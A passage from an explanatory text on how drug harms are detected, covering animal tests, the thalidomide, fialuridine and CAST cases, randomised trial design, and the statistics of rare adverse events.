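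The American biochemist Bruce Ames developed his mutation test in the early 1970s. It uses *Salmonella* bacteria with a damaged gene that leaves them unable to make histidine, a nutrient they need. Researchers spread millions of them on a plate that contains almost no histidine and add the drug. A bacterium can form a visible colony only if a new mutation repairs the damage, so extra colonies mean the drug causes mutations. Researchers also add an extract of rat liver, because the liver turns some harmless chemicals into dangerous ones. The test takes about two days. In 1975 Ames's group reported that about 90 per cent of the carcinogens they tried caused mutations, but later collections of chemicals gave lower figures. Some carcinogens do not work by damaging genes directly, and the test can miss them, as it does diethylstilbestrol.

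The two-year cancer study is the only one of the five designed to find harms that take a long time to appear. Two years is most of a rat's life, so the study is meant to represent decades of human exposure within a period that a company can wait. *Prediction of the Carcinogenic Potential of Human Pharmaceuticals* explains that regulators generally require the study for drugs that patients will take for six months or more, and that many scientists doubt its results. Too many drugs cause tumours in rats, perhaps only because the animals take high doses for so long.

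*Animal to human translation*, a review of comparisons between animal and human results, reports that Alden and colleagues compared rodent results with the cancer information on American drug labels. Of 287 drugs tested in rodents, 161 caused tumours. The rodent studies picked up 73 per cent of the drugs with evidence of cancer in people, but only 20 per cent of the drugs that caused tumours in rodents had such evidence. These figures imply about 32 correct warnings, 129 apparent false alarms and 12 missed drugs. Some of the apparent false alarms may have been correct, since a label can mention a human cancer only after somebody has detected it.

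### Industrial Bio-Test and good laboratory practice

Regulators seldom see the test animals, so they rely on laboratories to do the work they report. Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, near Chicago, was one of the largest American firms that tested drugs and pesticides for other companies. In 1976 Adrian Gross, an FDA pathologist, examined its long-term rat study of the painkiller naproxen and found results that were hard to believe. Investigators learned that many rats had died in a filthy animal room, that staff had replaced dead animals without recording it, and that reports contained results of tests nobody had done. In 1983 a federal jury convicted three former company officials of fraud.

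Replacing animals is especially damaging in a study of delayed harm. If a rat dies in month 14 and a young one replaces it, the new rat has had only ten months of exposure by month 24, which is little time to develop a tumour. Readers of the final report cannot distinguish it from the rats exposed for the full 24 months.

The FDA responded with rules on good laboratory practice, published in 1978 and effective in 1979. A laboratory must now write its plan before the study begins, put one named scientist in charge, and keep the original records and tissue samples. A separate unit within the laboratory must check the work, and government inspectors can compare the records with the report. An inspector can therefore establish that a rat study took place as described, but not whether rats react to the drug as people do.

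### From an animal dose to a human dose

Toxicologists have allowed for that uncertainty since the 1950s by dividing the animal dose by a safety factor. Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh of the FDA proposed a factor of 100 in 1954, for chemicals in food. An international committee on food additives adopted it in 1957, "in the absence of any evidence to the contrary". As Martin and colleagues stress, the number was arbitrary. It was meant to cover differences between animals and people, sick or sensitive people, and the combined effect of many additives. Toxicologists later reinterpreted it as 10 for the difference between species multiplied by 10 for the differences among people, and stopped relying on it to cover combined effects.

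Suppose rats show no harm at 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. The permitted human dose is then:

50 ÷ (10 × 10) = 0.5 mg/kg a day

An adult who weighs 70 kilograms could take in 35 milligrams a day.

For a new drug, researchers convert the animal dose into an equivalent human dose, which allows for the faster metabolism of small animals, and then usually divide by only 10. They use this smaller divisor because a medicine has to reach a dose at which it works, and because doctors can watch the first volunteers closely. *The acute effect of beta-guanidinopropionic acid versus creatine or placebo*, the plan for a trial in healthy men, uses an equivalent human dose of 15 mg/kg a day, divided by 10 to give 1.5 mg/kg. For a 75 kg man this came to 112.5 mg, which the researchers rounded down to 100 mg.

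Martin and colleagues show that defenders of the factor of 100 never claimed it was a worst-case allowance, although some people regard it as one. The toxicologist Andrew Renwick compared the few chemicals with good data and found that suitable factors ranged from 1.2 to 7,500. Regulators still use 100 unless they have a reason to change it. In its *Re‐evaluation of sucralose (E 955) as a food additive* (2026), the European Food Safety Authority decided that part of the factor was unnecessary, because the sweetener's only relevant effect probably arose in the gut and did not depend on how much reached the blood.

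### Thalidomide in mice and people

For thalidomide, a factor of 100 would have been far too small. Mice did not develop the typical malformations even at 4,000 mg/kg, while 0.5 mg/kg is enough to harm a human embryo (Kowalski, Caldas-Garcia and colleagues, 2021, *Comparative Genomics Identifies Putative Interspecies Mechanisms Underlying Crbn-Sall4-Linked Thalidomide Embryopathy*). Dividing the mouse dose by 100 gives 40 mg/kg, still 80 times the harmful human dose, so the factor would have had to be more than 8,000.

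Nobody could explain the difference for half a century. In 2010 Takumi Ito and colleagues discovered that thalidomide binds to cereblon, which belongs to a group of proteins that mark other proteins for destruction. Thalidomide changes which proteins cereblon marks. Researchers later found that one of the new targets is SALL4, a protein that switches on genes needed for growing limbs. People who inherit a faulty SALL4 gene can have limb defects much like those thalidomide causes. In mice and rats, cereblon differs from the human version at two places in the region where thalidomide binds, and the drug does not make it mark SALL4 for destruction.

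Belair, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Thalidomide Inhibits Human iPSC Mesendoderm Differentiation by Modulating CRBN-dependent Degradation of SALL4*, tested this explanation at Celgene, a company that sold thalidomide as a cancer drug. Thalidomide disrupted the development of human stem cells into the kind of tissue from which limbs grow. When they altered the cells' cereblon at the same two places to resemble the rodent version, thalidomide no longer had this effect. Changing one building block of SALL4 also protected the cells. Both sets of altered cells still reacted to retinoic acid, another chemical that deforms limbs, so the changes had not simply made them resistant to harmful chemicals in general.

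This is good evidence about cells in a dish, but the two genes probably don't fully explain what happens in people. Kowalski and colleagues point out that affected people vary in ways that differences in these genes do not explain, and other researchers have proposed additional target proteins.

People still disagree about whether tests in pregnant animals would have caught thalidomide in time. Shayne Gad, the editor of a textbook on animal models, wrote in 2007 that current procedures, or even American ones from thalidomide's era, would have identified the hazard. *The History of Thalidomide* defends animal experiments by arguing that nobody tested the drug in pregnant animals in time, so the disaster reflects badly on the company rather than on animal testing.

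Shanks, Greek and Greek (2009), in *Are animal models predictive for humans?*, reply that the test would have settled nothing. After the disaster, researchers gave thalidomide to about 10 strains of rats, 15 strains of mice, 11 breeds of rabbits and many other species, and produced malformations only occasionally. The animals whose young had phocomelia had received 25 to 150 times the human dose. Shanks and colleagues ask how anyone could have known beforehand which species' results to rely on. Monkeys react to thalidomide much as people do, but only eight of 15 other suspected human teratogens caused malformations when researchers tested them in primates.

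Whether animal testing would have revealed thalidomide's danger depends on which test a company would have run. In the 1950s it would most likely have used rats, as the developer of meprobamate did, and seen no limb defects. The rule introduced after thalidomide requires a second species, normally the rabbit, and Kowalski and colleagues list two common laboratory breeds, the Chinchilla and the New Zealand white, in which the drug damages limbs. A company following that rule would probably have seen malformed rabbits. Shanks and colleagues are right that this would not have proved a danger to people, but other sedatives were available, and a regulator could have kept this one away from pregnant women on much weaker evidence than proof. Because the rule was written with thalidomide in mind, its success with thalidomide doesn't show how well it would detect other teratogens.

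### How often animals and people agree

*Concordance of the Toxicity of Pharmaceuticals in Humans and in Animals* (Olson, Betton and colleagues, 2000) is the most cited attempt to measure the agreement between animal and human toxicity. Twelve drug companies listed 221 serious harms they had seen in clinical trials of 150 drugs. Each harm had made the company stop developing the drug, limit the dose, monitor drug levels or exclude some patients. The companies' own toxicologists then looked back at the animal studies and scored a match if the drug had damaged the same organ in at least one species.

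Animal tests matched 71 per cent of the human harms in the study. Non-rodents alone, mostly dogs, matched 63 per cent, and rodents alone matched 43 per cent. Agreement was best for blood disorders (91 per cent), the gut (85 per cent) and the heart and circulation (80 per cent). It was much worse for the liver, with 17 matches out of 31, and the skin, with 5 out of 14. Animals also cannot report a headache or dizziness. Of the matches, 94 per cent appeared within a month of dosing. Low doses usually don't explain the misses, since about 90 per cent of the animal studies that missed a harm had raised the dose until toxicity limited it.

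The most important result for delayed and rare harms is that animal and human findings agreed less often in later stages of testing. Animwal tests had matched 75 per cent of the harms that appeared in the first, small human trials, 58 per cent of those in the second phase and 52 per cent of those in the large third phase. Harms that emerge late in testing are either slow to develop or uncommon, and the survey did not record which. Only four of the 221 harms were of the unpredictable kind unrelated to dose.

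Animal tests have an even worse record at predicting harms found after a drug goes on sale. Olson and colleagues cite two reviews of harms that led companies to withdraw drugs between about 1960 and 1990. In one, animal data could have predicted 4 of 24 cases. In the other, 6 of 114 harms had a counterpart in animals. These figures are low partly because of selection, since a drug that badly injured dogs often would not have reached the market. They still mean that most harms found after a drug goes on sale are ones that animals do not show.

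Critics object that the 71 per cent figure measures only sensitivity, the share of human harms that animals also showed. A test that flagged every drug as toxic to every organ would score 100 per cent. Olson and colleagues acknowledged that they had collected no data on false alarms. Shanks and colleagues add that the companies had an interest in the result, and that counting a match in any one species makes a match too easy to find. They want to know how often a positive animal result correctly predicts harm in humans.

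A later industry study of 182 drugs did count false alarms. According to *Six decades of evidence*, animals showed 48 per cent of the harms seen in people, and gave a clean result for 84 per cent of the harms that did not occur in people. A positive animal result was right 43 per cent of the time and a clean one 86 per cent. Liu and Fan (2026), in *A large-scale concordance study of toxicity findings across preclinical species and humans*, take the last figure to mean that a clean animal study strongly predicts safety. That seems too generous, because the four percentages fit together only if about 20 per cent of the possible harms in the study occurred in people. Both kinds of result are useful, but a clean one lowered the chance of harm only from 20 per cent to 14 per cent, and a positive one raised it only to 43 per cent.

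Even with larger databases, the main difficulty is that nobody knows what the drugs that companies dropped after animal studies would have done to patients. Liu and Fan, who work at Johnson & Johnson, compared animal and human findings for 7,565 drugs and found 850 kinds of harm for which the two were significantly linked, but they could include only drugs that people had taken. So no one can say how many disasters animal studies prevented or how many good medicines they kept from patients.

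### Fialuridine

In 1993 researchers at the US National Institutes of Health gave fialuridine, a new antiviral drug, to 15 people with hepatitis B. The treatment was meant to last six months. Peltz and Glenn's *Fialuridine Induces Acute Liver Failure in Chimeric TK-NOG Mice* describes how virus levels fell during the first eight weeks and patients reported few problems. By week 13 the researchers had to stop the trial. Seven patients developed liver failure. Five died, and the other two survived only because they received transplants. *TGN1412*, a history of a different trial disaster, notes that patients kept falling ill after their last dose of fialuridine.

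Mice, rats, dogs and monkeys given fialuridine had shown no sign of liver injury at up to 1,000 times the human dose, according to *Key Challenges and Opportunities Associated with the Use of In Vitro Models*. The drug interferes with DNA copying in mitochondria, which supply a cell with energy. The cell can keep working for weeks with the mitochondria it already has, which explains the delay. Peltz and Glenn report some evidence that a transport protein lets the drug into human mitochondria, and that mouse mitochondria lack this protein. If so, a longer mouse study would not have revealed the liver injury.

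Earlier human trials had also missed the harm. *2′-Fluorinated nucleoside chemistry for new drug discovery* reports that 67 patients had taken fialuridine for two to four weeks without apparent liver damage. Within six months of treatment, three of them died of liver disease and one of pancreatitis. Doctors expect liver disease in people with hepatitis B, and investigators reconsidered these deaths as possible delayed effects of the drug only after the 1993 trial.

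### Replacing animal tests

Human cells can reveal some of what animals miss. In one laboratory model, fialuridine was at least 20 times as toxic to human liver cells as to rat liver cells. Peltz and Glenn reproduced the liver failure in mice whose livers contained human cells. The usual cell test for birth defects uses mouse stem cells, which, like mice, barely respond to thalidomide. Belair and colleagues describe a version with human stem cells that responds to low concentrations of the drug and correctly classified 94 per cent of a selection of chemicals.

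However, researchers developed or demonstrated these methods on drugs whose effects they already knew. Shanks and colleagues raise the same objection to animal tests for thalidomide, and it could also be raised when researchers try out detection methods on AI models they deliberately trained to misbehave. Cell cultures also do not include the mother's body, an immune system or other organs, and most do not last long enough to imitate years of treatment.

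Animal testing requirements have loosened gradually. In 2020 the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where drug regulators and companies agree on common test requirements, opened its guideline on reproductive tests to alternative methods, although *Comprehensive Search for Genes Involved in Thalidomide Teratogenicity* points out that the guideline does not specify which ones. In 2022 the ICH revised its cancer guideline to let companies skip the two-year rat study in some cases. *Developing a pragmatic consensus procedure supporting the ICH S1B(R1) weight of evidence* explains that a company must show from six kinds of existing evidence that the study would add nothing useful. The same year Congress passed the FDA Modernization Act 2.0, which lets companies use other methods in place of animal tests to support a new drug.

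The FDA went further in April 2025, when it announced a plan to make animal studies the exception within three to five years. It began with monoclonal antibodies, which are drugs made from immune proteins and often behave differently in animals than in people. In December 2025 it proposed dropping or shortening the six-month monkey studies for many of them. The British government published its own strategy in November 2025, which aims to cut some drug studies in dogs and monkeys by at least 35 per cent by 2030.

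Companies still test most new drugs on animals before testing them on people. Mallillin, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Body Weight*, recommend treating a human dose calculated from animal data as a starting hypothesis and checking it against human cells and computer models of the body before anyone takes the drug.

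## Randomised trials

Ill people often get worse whatever they take, so researchers use randomised trials to find out how many would have got worse without the drug.

### The parts of a trial

A trial needs a comparison group, which shows the background rate of illness and death among similar patients. In the eighteenth century, the British naval surgeon James Lind gave six pairs of sailors with scurvy different remedies, and the pair who ate oranges and lemons did best. Comparison patients today may get a placebo (a dummy treatment), no treatment or another drug. Using another drug can make harms harder to interpret. Readers of the rofecoxib trial could credit naproxen, the comparison drug, with protecting the heart because the trial had no placebo group that could have shown otherwise.

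The groups must also be alike at the start, which is unlikely if doctors decide who gets the drug. Junod notes that doctors tend to choose their healthier patients for an experimental treatment, which makes the drug look better and safer than it is. Random allocation, by coin toss or a table of random numbers, does not depend on a patient's age, health or any other trait, including those nobody has thought to measure. The groups can still differ by chance, but statisticians can calculate how large such differences are likely to be.

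Suppose eight patients have a deadly disease, and researchers draw lots to choose four for a new drug. Those four live and the other four die. If the drug does nothing, the same four would have lived anyway, and the draw happened to pick exactly them. There are 70 ways to choose four people from eight, so the chance of this is 1 in 70. The calculation depends only on the draw being fair, however ill each patient was.

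Randomisation is little help if the doctor enrolling patients can see which treatment comes next. A doctor who knows that the next patient will get a placebo can hold back a very sick patient until the drug is next. Researchers therefore conceal each assignment, in a sealed envelope or at a central office, until the doctor has enrolled the patient.

Blinding protects the trial after that point. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor the researchers know who is taking the drug. Otherwise, patients on the new drug might report headaches they would normally ignore, and their doctors might order more tests and find more illness. Blinding matters less for deaths, which are hard to miscount. It can fail if patients guess from side effects what they are taking.

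When the trial ends, researchers count all patients in the group they were randomly assigned to, even those who stopped taking their pills. The Coronary Drug Project, an American trial of drugs for men who had survived a heart attack, shows why. Among the men assigned to the cholesterol drug clofibrate, 15 per cent of those who took most of their capsules died within five years, compared with 25 per cent of those who did not. The placebo group had the same pattern, with 15 per cent and 28 per cent, so the gap was not evidence that clofibrate worked. Men who took most of their capsules evidently differed from the others in ways that affected survival. Counting by assigned group avoids mistaking such differences for effects of the drug, but it can also make a harm look smaller than it is, because patients who quit the drug early still count as users.

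Finally, somebody has to watch for harm while the trial is running. Doctors who saw the results so far might stop enrolling patients or treat them differently, and the drug's maker has money at stake. Large trials therefore often have an independent board of doctors and statisticians that reviews the results at intervals and can recommend stopping. Frequent checks increase the risk of a false alarm. A drug with no effect has a 5 per cent chance of showing a "significant" difference if the board tests it once at the usual 5 per cent level, and about a 14 per cent chance if the board tests it five times as the data accumulate. Boards therefore require stronger evidence at early checks.

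### The streptomycin trial

In 1947 Britain's Medical Research Council began testing streptomycin, a new antibiotic from the United States, against tuberculosis of the lungs. Britain could not afford enough of the drug for everyone, so the council could justify leaving some patients untreated, and the statistician Austin Bradford Hill designed a trial that chose those patients at random. American researchers had plenty of the drug and treated patients freely, but Junod writes that their results were less conclusive.

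The trial enrolled 107 young people with severe, recent tuberculosis in both lungs, for whom bed rest was the only suitable treatment apart from streptomycin. The organisers randomly assigned 55 to streptomycin and bed rest, and 52 to bed rest alone. Hill used random numbers to set the order of assignments, which was kept secret in numbered, sealed envelopes. Staff at the central office opened a patient's envelope only after a panel had accepted the patient, and then told the hospital which treatment to give. The James Lind Library's *Streptomycin treatment of pulmonary tuberculosis* calls the council's 1948 report a landmark because it described in detail how the organisers kept doctors from knowing the next assignment.

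The streptomycin trial was not double-blind. Patients on the drug had injections four times a day for four months, and the researchers did not want to give the others placebo injections. But the specialists who judged the chest X-rays did not know which patients had received the drug.

After six months, 4 of the 55 patients on streptomycin had died (7 per cent), compared with 14 of the 52 on bed rest alone (27 per cent). A difference that large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. X-rays showed considerable improvement in 28 of the patients on streptomycin and 4 of those on bed rest alone. If those four had been taking streptomycin, their doctors would have credited the drug.

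The results after a year were less impressive. By then 12 treated patients and 24 untreated ones had died, so the two groups lost almost the same number between the sixth and twelfth months (8 and 10). In many treated patients the bacteria had become resistant to the drug. The one-year deaths support the claim that the drug saved some patients and only delayed death for others, which is more modest than Junod's statement that Hill showed conclusively that streptomycin could cure tuberculosis.

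Hill and his colleagues adopted this method because streptomycin was scarce and they wanted a fair comparison, not because of a drug disaster. Parts of it were much older. In 1835 sceptical doctors in Nuremberg tested a homeopathic remedy by shuffling numbered vials, so that neither they nor the participants knew which held the remedy.

### Why Hill chose random numbers

Before 1948, researchers who wanted a fair comparison usually relied on alternation, giving the treatment to every second patient. In 1898 the Danish doctor Johannes Fibiger published a well-known trial of this kind, in which diphtheria patients admitted on alternate days received a serum. The weakness of alternation is that anyone can work out what the next patient will get.

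In 1933 the Medical Research Council asked Hill to review a trial of a serum for pneumonia, in which doctors were supposed to give the serum to every other patient. There was evidence that they had put older patients in the untreated group to avoid wasting serum on them. Hill's report was so critical that the council's secretary would not release it even to the doctors who had run the trial.

Historians have disagreed about whether this experience or statistical theory led Hill to random numbers. Ronald Fisher developed the theory for crop experiments in the 1920s. He showed that random allocation leaves all the differences between two groups, known and unknown, to chance, which makes calculations like the one in 70 valid. Many accounts credit Fisher with inspiring the streptomycin trial. Iain Chalmers, a British researcher who has written extensively on the history of trials, argued instead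 that Hill wanted to stop doctors from influencing who got the drug.

The evidence favours Chalmers. Hill told a meeting in 1982 that the idea had not come from Fisher, whose methods he thought too elaborate for medicine. In the 1955 edition of his textbook, Hill gave practical reasons for preferring random numbers. A doctor who knows which group the next patient will join may be biased when deciding whether to admit that patient, or may overcorrect for fear of being biased.

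It is less clear whether Hill set Fisher's theory aside deliberately or had never fully understood it. Hill said that he left the word "randomization" out of his early teaching to avoid frightening doctors. But in his 1937 textbook, four years after he had reviewed the pneumonia trial, he described alternation as a form of random allocation and said that no bias could enter. Near the end of his life he still thought that strict alternation would probably be random. He also admitted to Fisher that the mathematics was always beyond him.

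The Canadian medical statistician Donald Mainland showed that the theory could be taught to doctors. His 1952 textbook explained that only strictly random allocation lets researchers judge how far the groups may differ, whereas alternation may leave bias in place and lets doctors manipulate the groups. In the 1963 edition he pointed out that the patients who come to a hospital are not a random sample. Elsewhere he said that skipping randomisation because one can't see a source of bias is like trusting laboratory glassware because it doesn't look dirty. Hill's book was far more influential than Mainland's, which may be one reason doctors took so long to give up alternation. In trials of pregnancy and newborn care, alternation and similar methods were the main approach until the early 1960s and still accounted for nearly a quarter of trials in the late 1970s.

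### How controlled trials became a legal requirement

Many researchers in the 1950s did not use a comparison group. Junod cites an expert's estimate from 1951 that 45 per cent of clinical trials had none. William Goodrich, later the FDA's chief counsel, recalled that companies gathered evidence by having a company doctor hand out samples to local physicians, who wrote back that they had tried the drug on eight patients and "they all got along fine".

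The 1962 amendments changed this by requiring companies to prove effectiveness through "adequate and well-controlled" studies. The phrase was a last-minute compromise, and the drug industry did not fully appreciate what it had accepted, though a government lawyer remarked that the wording "gives us all kinds of power". The law did not define the phrase, and for several years companies learned what the FDA wanted mainly from its rejection letters.

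The FDA had to define what counted as evidence that a drug worked when it reviewed older drugs. The 1962 law also applied to drugs that the agency had allowed onto the market since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. According to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*, about 4,000 of these were still on sale. In 1966 the agency hired the National Academy of Sciences to assess them, in what became known as the Drug Efficacy Study. Thirty panels of six experts spent three years reviewing about 3,400 formulations with 16,000 approved uses. They judged only 12 per cent of the drugs effective for everything their makers claimed.

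Companies fought to keep their products on the market. When the FDA tried to withdraw Panalba, a combination drug made by Upjohn, a court blocked the withdrawal, and the agency faced the prospect of a formal hearing for every drug. In response, it drafted new rules in 1969 and finalised them in 1970. Under these rules, a company could get a hearing only if it was reasonably likely to produce results from well-controlled trials, and it needed positive results from at least two such trials.

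The rules accepted four kinds of comparison: with a placebo, no treatment, another drug, or records of earlier patients. Studies with no comparison did not count as evidence that a drug worked. The courts upheld the rules, and by the end of 1971 the FDA had considered dozens of requests for hearings and found none that justified one.

By 1984 the FDA had finished almost all of the review. It found that about a third of the new drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 were ineffective, and Junod reports that more than 1,000 drugs and combinations left the market. "Ineffective" meant that nobody had produced adequate evidence of a benefit, so a few of these drugs may have worked. Patients had risked the drugs' side effects for up to several decades without good reason to expect any benefit.

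The old files also contained weak evidence on safety. Robert Temple, who joined the FDA in 1972, called most of the studies that companies had submitted under the 1938 Act "inadequate beyond belief". Many of the studies had no written plan, and almost none had a plan for statistical analysis.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

People who have survived a heart attack often have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Those with many extra beats are more likely to die suddenly, usually because the heart's rhythm breaks down altogether. In the 1980s many cardiologists reasoned that suppressing the extra beats with a drug should prevent some of these deaths. The FDA approved two drugs that suppressed them very well, flecainide in 1985 and encainide in 1986. Doctors prescribed them widely, including to patients without symptoms, but nobody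 had shown that these patients lived longer.

The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute started the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) in 1987 to find out. Some doctors objected that it was unethical to give half the patients a placebo. The trial's planners expected the drugs to help or do nothing, and at first intended to test only for a benefit.

Doctors first tried the drugs openly on each patient, looking for one that suppressed at least 80 per cent of the extra beats. They found one for about three-quarters of the patients. These patients were then randomly assigned to either the drug that had worked or a matching placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which they were taking. This design favoured the drugs, because the comparison excluded patients whom the drugs had failed to help or had killed in the opening weeks.

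The independent board saw the results with the treatments labelled only by code. In April 1989, less than two years after enrolment began, it recommended stopping encainide and flecainide because too many of the patients taking them had died. Echt, Liebson and colleagues published the full count of deaths, covering an average of ten months of treatment, in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991.

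| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rhythm failure | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart conditions | 17 | 5 |
| Causes unrelated to the heart | 3 | 5 |
| **All causes** | **63 (8.3%)** | **26 (3.5%)** |

The drugs caused about one extra death for every 21 patients who took them. They slow the electrical signals that make the heart muscle contract, and in a heart scarred by an earlier attack this can set off the fatal rhythms they were meant to prevent. A third drug, moricizine, stayed in the trial until 1991. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients taking it died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 not taking it.

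This harm was common and often appeared within months, yet the doctors who prescribed the drugs had not recognised it. At the trial's death rates, a doctor with 20 such patients would see an average of 0.7 deaths in ten months without the drug and 1.7 with it. About one doctor in six would see no deaths among 20 patients on the drug. When a patient did die, the death looked like the result of heart disease, and the doctor could see on every patient's heart recording that the drug was working.

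Comparing patients who responded to the drugs with those who did not would also have been misleading. Patients whose extra beats are easy to suppress are probably at lower risk to begin with. Everyone in the placebo group had responded to a drug during the trial period, and they died less often than the planners had expected, even though they were no longer taking it. A doctor who noticed that responders lived longer would have credited the drug, much as a reader of the clofibrate figures might have credited clofibrate.

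### Surrogate endpoints

The extra heartbeats were a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that researchers use in place of the outcome that matters. The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) contrasts surrogates with clinical endpoints, which reflect how a patient "feels, functions, or survives". Blood pressure is a surrogate for strokes, and tumour size is often a surrogate for survival. Researchers can usually measure a surrogate sooner or more precisely than the outcome, so trials that use surrogates can be shorter or smaller.

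A surrogate can mislead in two ways. It may be a sign of the disease without being a cause of death, as extra beats may be a sign of a badly damaged heart. Suppressing them would then neither help nor harm patients. A drug may also affect survival in a way unrelated to the surrogate, and only this can explain why deaths rose in CAST. Even a large, well-randomised trial can't detect such an effect if it measures only heartbeats.

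Some surrogates have proved reliable. Junod notes that the FDA approved the first statin in 1987 because it lowered cholesterol. Seven years later, a Scandinavian trial of another statin, simvastatin, showed that such drugs could save lives: 182 of 2,221 patients on the drug died, compared with 256 of 2,223 on placebo. *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) gives the example of imatinib, a leukaemia drug that the FDA approved in 2001 on the basis of blood counts. Deaths from the disease then fell so sharply that the drop shows in national statistics. In both cases, however, doctors had to count deaths to learn that the surrogate was reliable.

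Surrogates remained in use after CAST. In 1992, partly in response to AIDS, the FDA adopted rules that let it approve drugs for serious diseases based on a surrogate that was "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, usually with further studies once the drug was on sale. This can be a sensible risk for a patient who will soon die without treatment. But relying on a surrogate weakens the evidence on safety, because it shortens the trial and gives delayed harms less time to appear.

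### One trial or two

For decades the FDA normally expected two successful trials before it approved a drug. In 1997 Congress allowed it to accept one trial with other supporting evidence, and the exception became common. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) reviewed the drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that from 2017 approvals were most often based on one study.

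In February 2026 Vinay Prasad and Martin Makary, then two of the FDA's most senior officials, announced that one trial plus supporting evidence would be the default. The supporting evidence can come, for example, from laboratory work on how the drug acts or from related drugs. They acknowledged the statistical case for two trials, which is that a useless drug has about a 250 in 10,000 chance of appearing to work in one trial and about a 6 in 10,000 chance of appearing to work in both. But they argued that companies no longer choose drugs to test by guesswork, and that a second trial cannot make up for bad design.

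The strength of their argument depends on how many of the drugs that reach this stage work. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs in trials that detect a working drug 90 per cent of the time. If half the drugs work, a single trial of each will produce 450 true successes and about 12 false ones, so fewer than 3 per cent of the successes are false. If only one drug in ten works, the trials will produce 90 true successes and about 22 false ones, and the false share rises to a fifth. Requiring a second trial would cut that share to less than 1 per cent. The FDA accepts this reasoning in its draft guidance of June 2026 and warns that the usual statistical threshold may be too lenient for a single trial when a drug seemed unlikely to work before the trial.

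The policy is not yet settled. In *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, Al-Faruque (2026) reported that former senior FDA officials were concerned about how Makary and Prasad had developed and announced the policy. Makary and Prasad have since left their posts. The draft guidance is not binding, and public comment closed in September. According to Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*, leaders of the European Medicines Agency argued that month against making one trial a "rigid, default position". The agency has accepted single trials since 2001, but only when the results are exceptionally strong.

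Prasad and Makary say that the FDA may still ask for a second trial when the first one measures a surrogate endpoint. Their figures cover the risk of approving a drug that does not work, but not the risk of missing a harm. A second trial also adds patients in whom a harm could appear, and it can show whether an unexpected excess of deaths in the first trial was due to chance.

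## How many patients it takes to see a rare harm

A larger trial is more likely to include at least one patient with a rare harm. The number of patients needed depends on how often the drug causes the harm and how often people get the same illness without the drug.

### The rule of three

Suppose a drug injures a fraction *p* of its users, and nobody else ever gets that injury. Each patient escapes with probability 1 − *p*. If one patient's injury makes another's no more or less likely, all *n* patients escape with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one case is therefore:

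1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 3,000 patients take a drug in trials, a harm that affects 1 in 1,000 users has a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once. The chance is 26 per cent for a harm that affects 1 in 10,000, and 3 per cent for one that affects 1 in 100,000.

Researchers more often face the reverse problem. A trial has ended without a single case, and they want to know how common the harm could still be. They look for the rate at which so lucky a result would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

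(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in a 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* If none of *n* patients suffers a harm, we can be 95 per cent confident that its true rate is at most 3/*n*. For 3,000 patients the limit is 1 in 1,000, so a drug that harmed none of them could still injure 1,000 of every million people who take it. The same arithmetic applies to test runs of an AI system, if the runs are independent.

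*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied the rule to published reports on keyhole surgery. None of the reports recorded an injury to a major blood vessel that killed a patient or led to the loss of a limb. The true rate could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 in the report with the most operations and 12 in 100 in the one with the fewest.

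3/*n* is an upper limit on the rate, not a best guess at it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) argues that doctors should also use what they knew before the trial. It uses Hanley and Lippman-Hand's example of a new dye for X-ray examinations. The old dye caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and 167 patients have had the new one without a reaction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8 per cent, 12 times the old dye's rate. Winkler and colleagues start from the judgement that the new dye is probably about as safe as the old one, add the results from the 167 patients, and get an upper limit of 0.11 per cent.

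Most of that reassurance comes from the starting judgement rather than from the patient data. If the new dye were exactly as dangerous as the old one, there would still be a 78 per cent chance of seeing no reactions among 167 people. There is little basis for such a judgement about a new kind of drug, but the rule of three at least shows what the trial alone can rule out.

A trial only just large enough to show one case of a harm is too small to measure how common the harm is. *Safety and Effectiveness of Motherwort Injection for Hemostasis and Menstrual Regulation* (2026) is the plan for a study of an injection made from the herb motherwort. An earlier reaction rate was 0.079 per cent. At that rate, about 3,800 patients would give a 95 per cent chance of at least one reaction, but would have only three reactions on average. The researchers chose 20,000 patients, who should have about 16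 reactions.

### The effect of the background rate

A harm that affects 1 user in 2,000 has a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once among 6,000 patients. If almost nobody gets the illness without taking the drug, one case may be enough to raise concern, even in a study with no comparison group, according to the FDA's *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005).

Now suppose the drug causes heart attacks instead, again in 1 extra user in 2,000, and that 1 patient in 200 would have one without the drug. Among 6,000 patients on a placebo we expect 30 heart attacks, and among 6,000 on the drug we expect 33. But chance alone typically shifts the difference between two groups of this size by about eight cases, so the trial would have only about a 6 per cent chance of showing a statistically significant excess.

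Statisticians usually plan a trial to have 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it is real. Let *b* again be the background rate and *e* the rate of extra cases, and let each arm of the trial have *n* patients. The difference between the two observed rates varies by chance with this standard deviation:

√{[*b*(1 − *b*) + (*b* + *e*)(1 − *b* − *e*)] / *n*}

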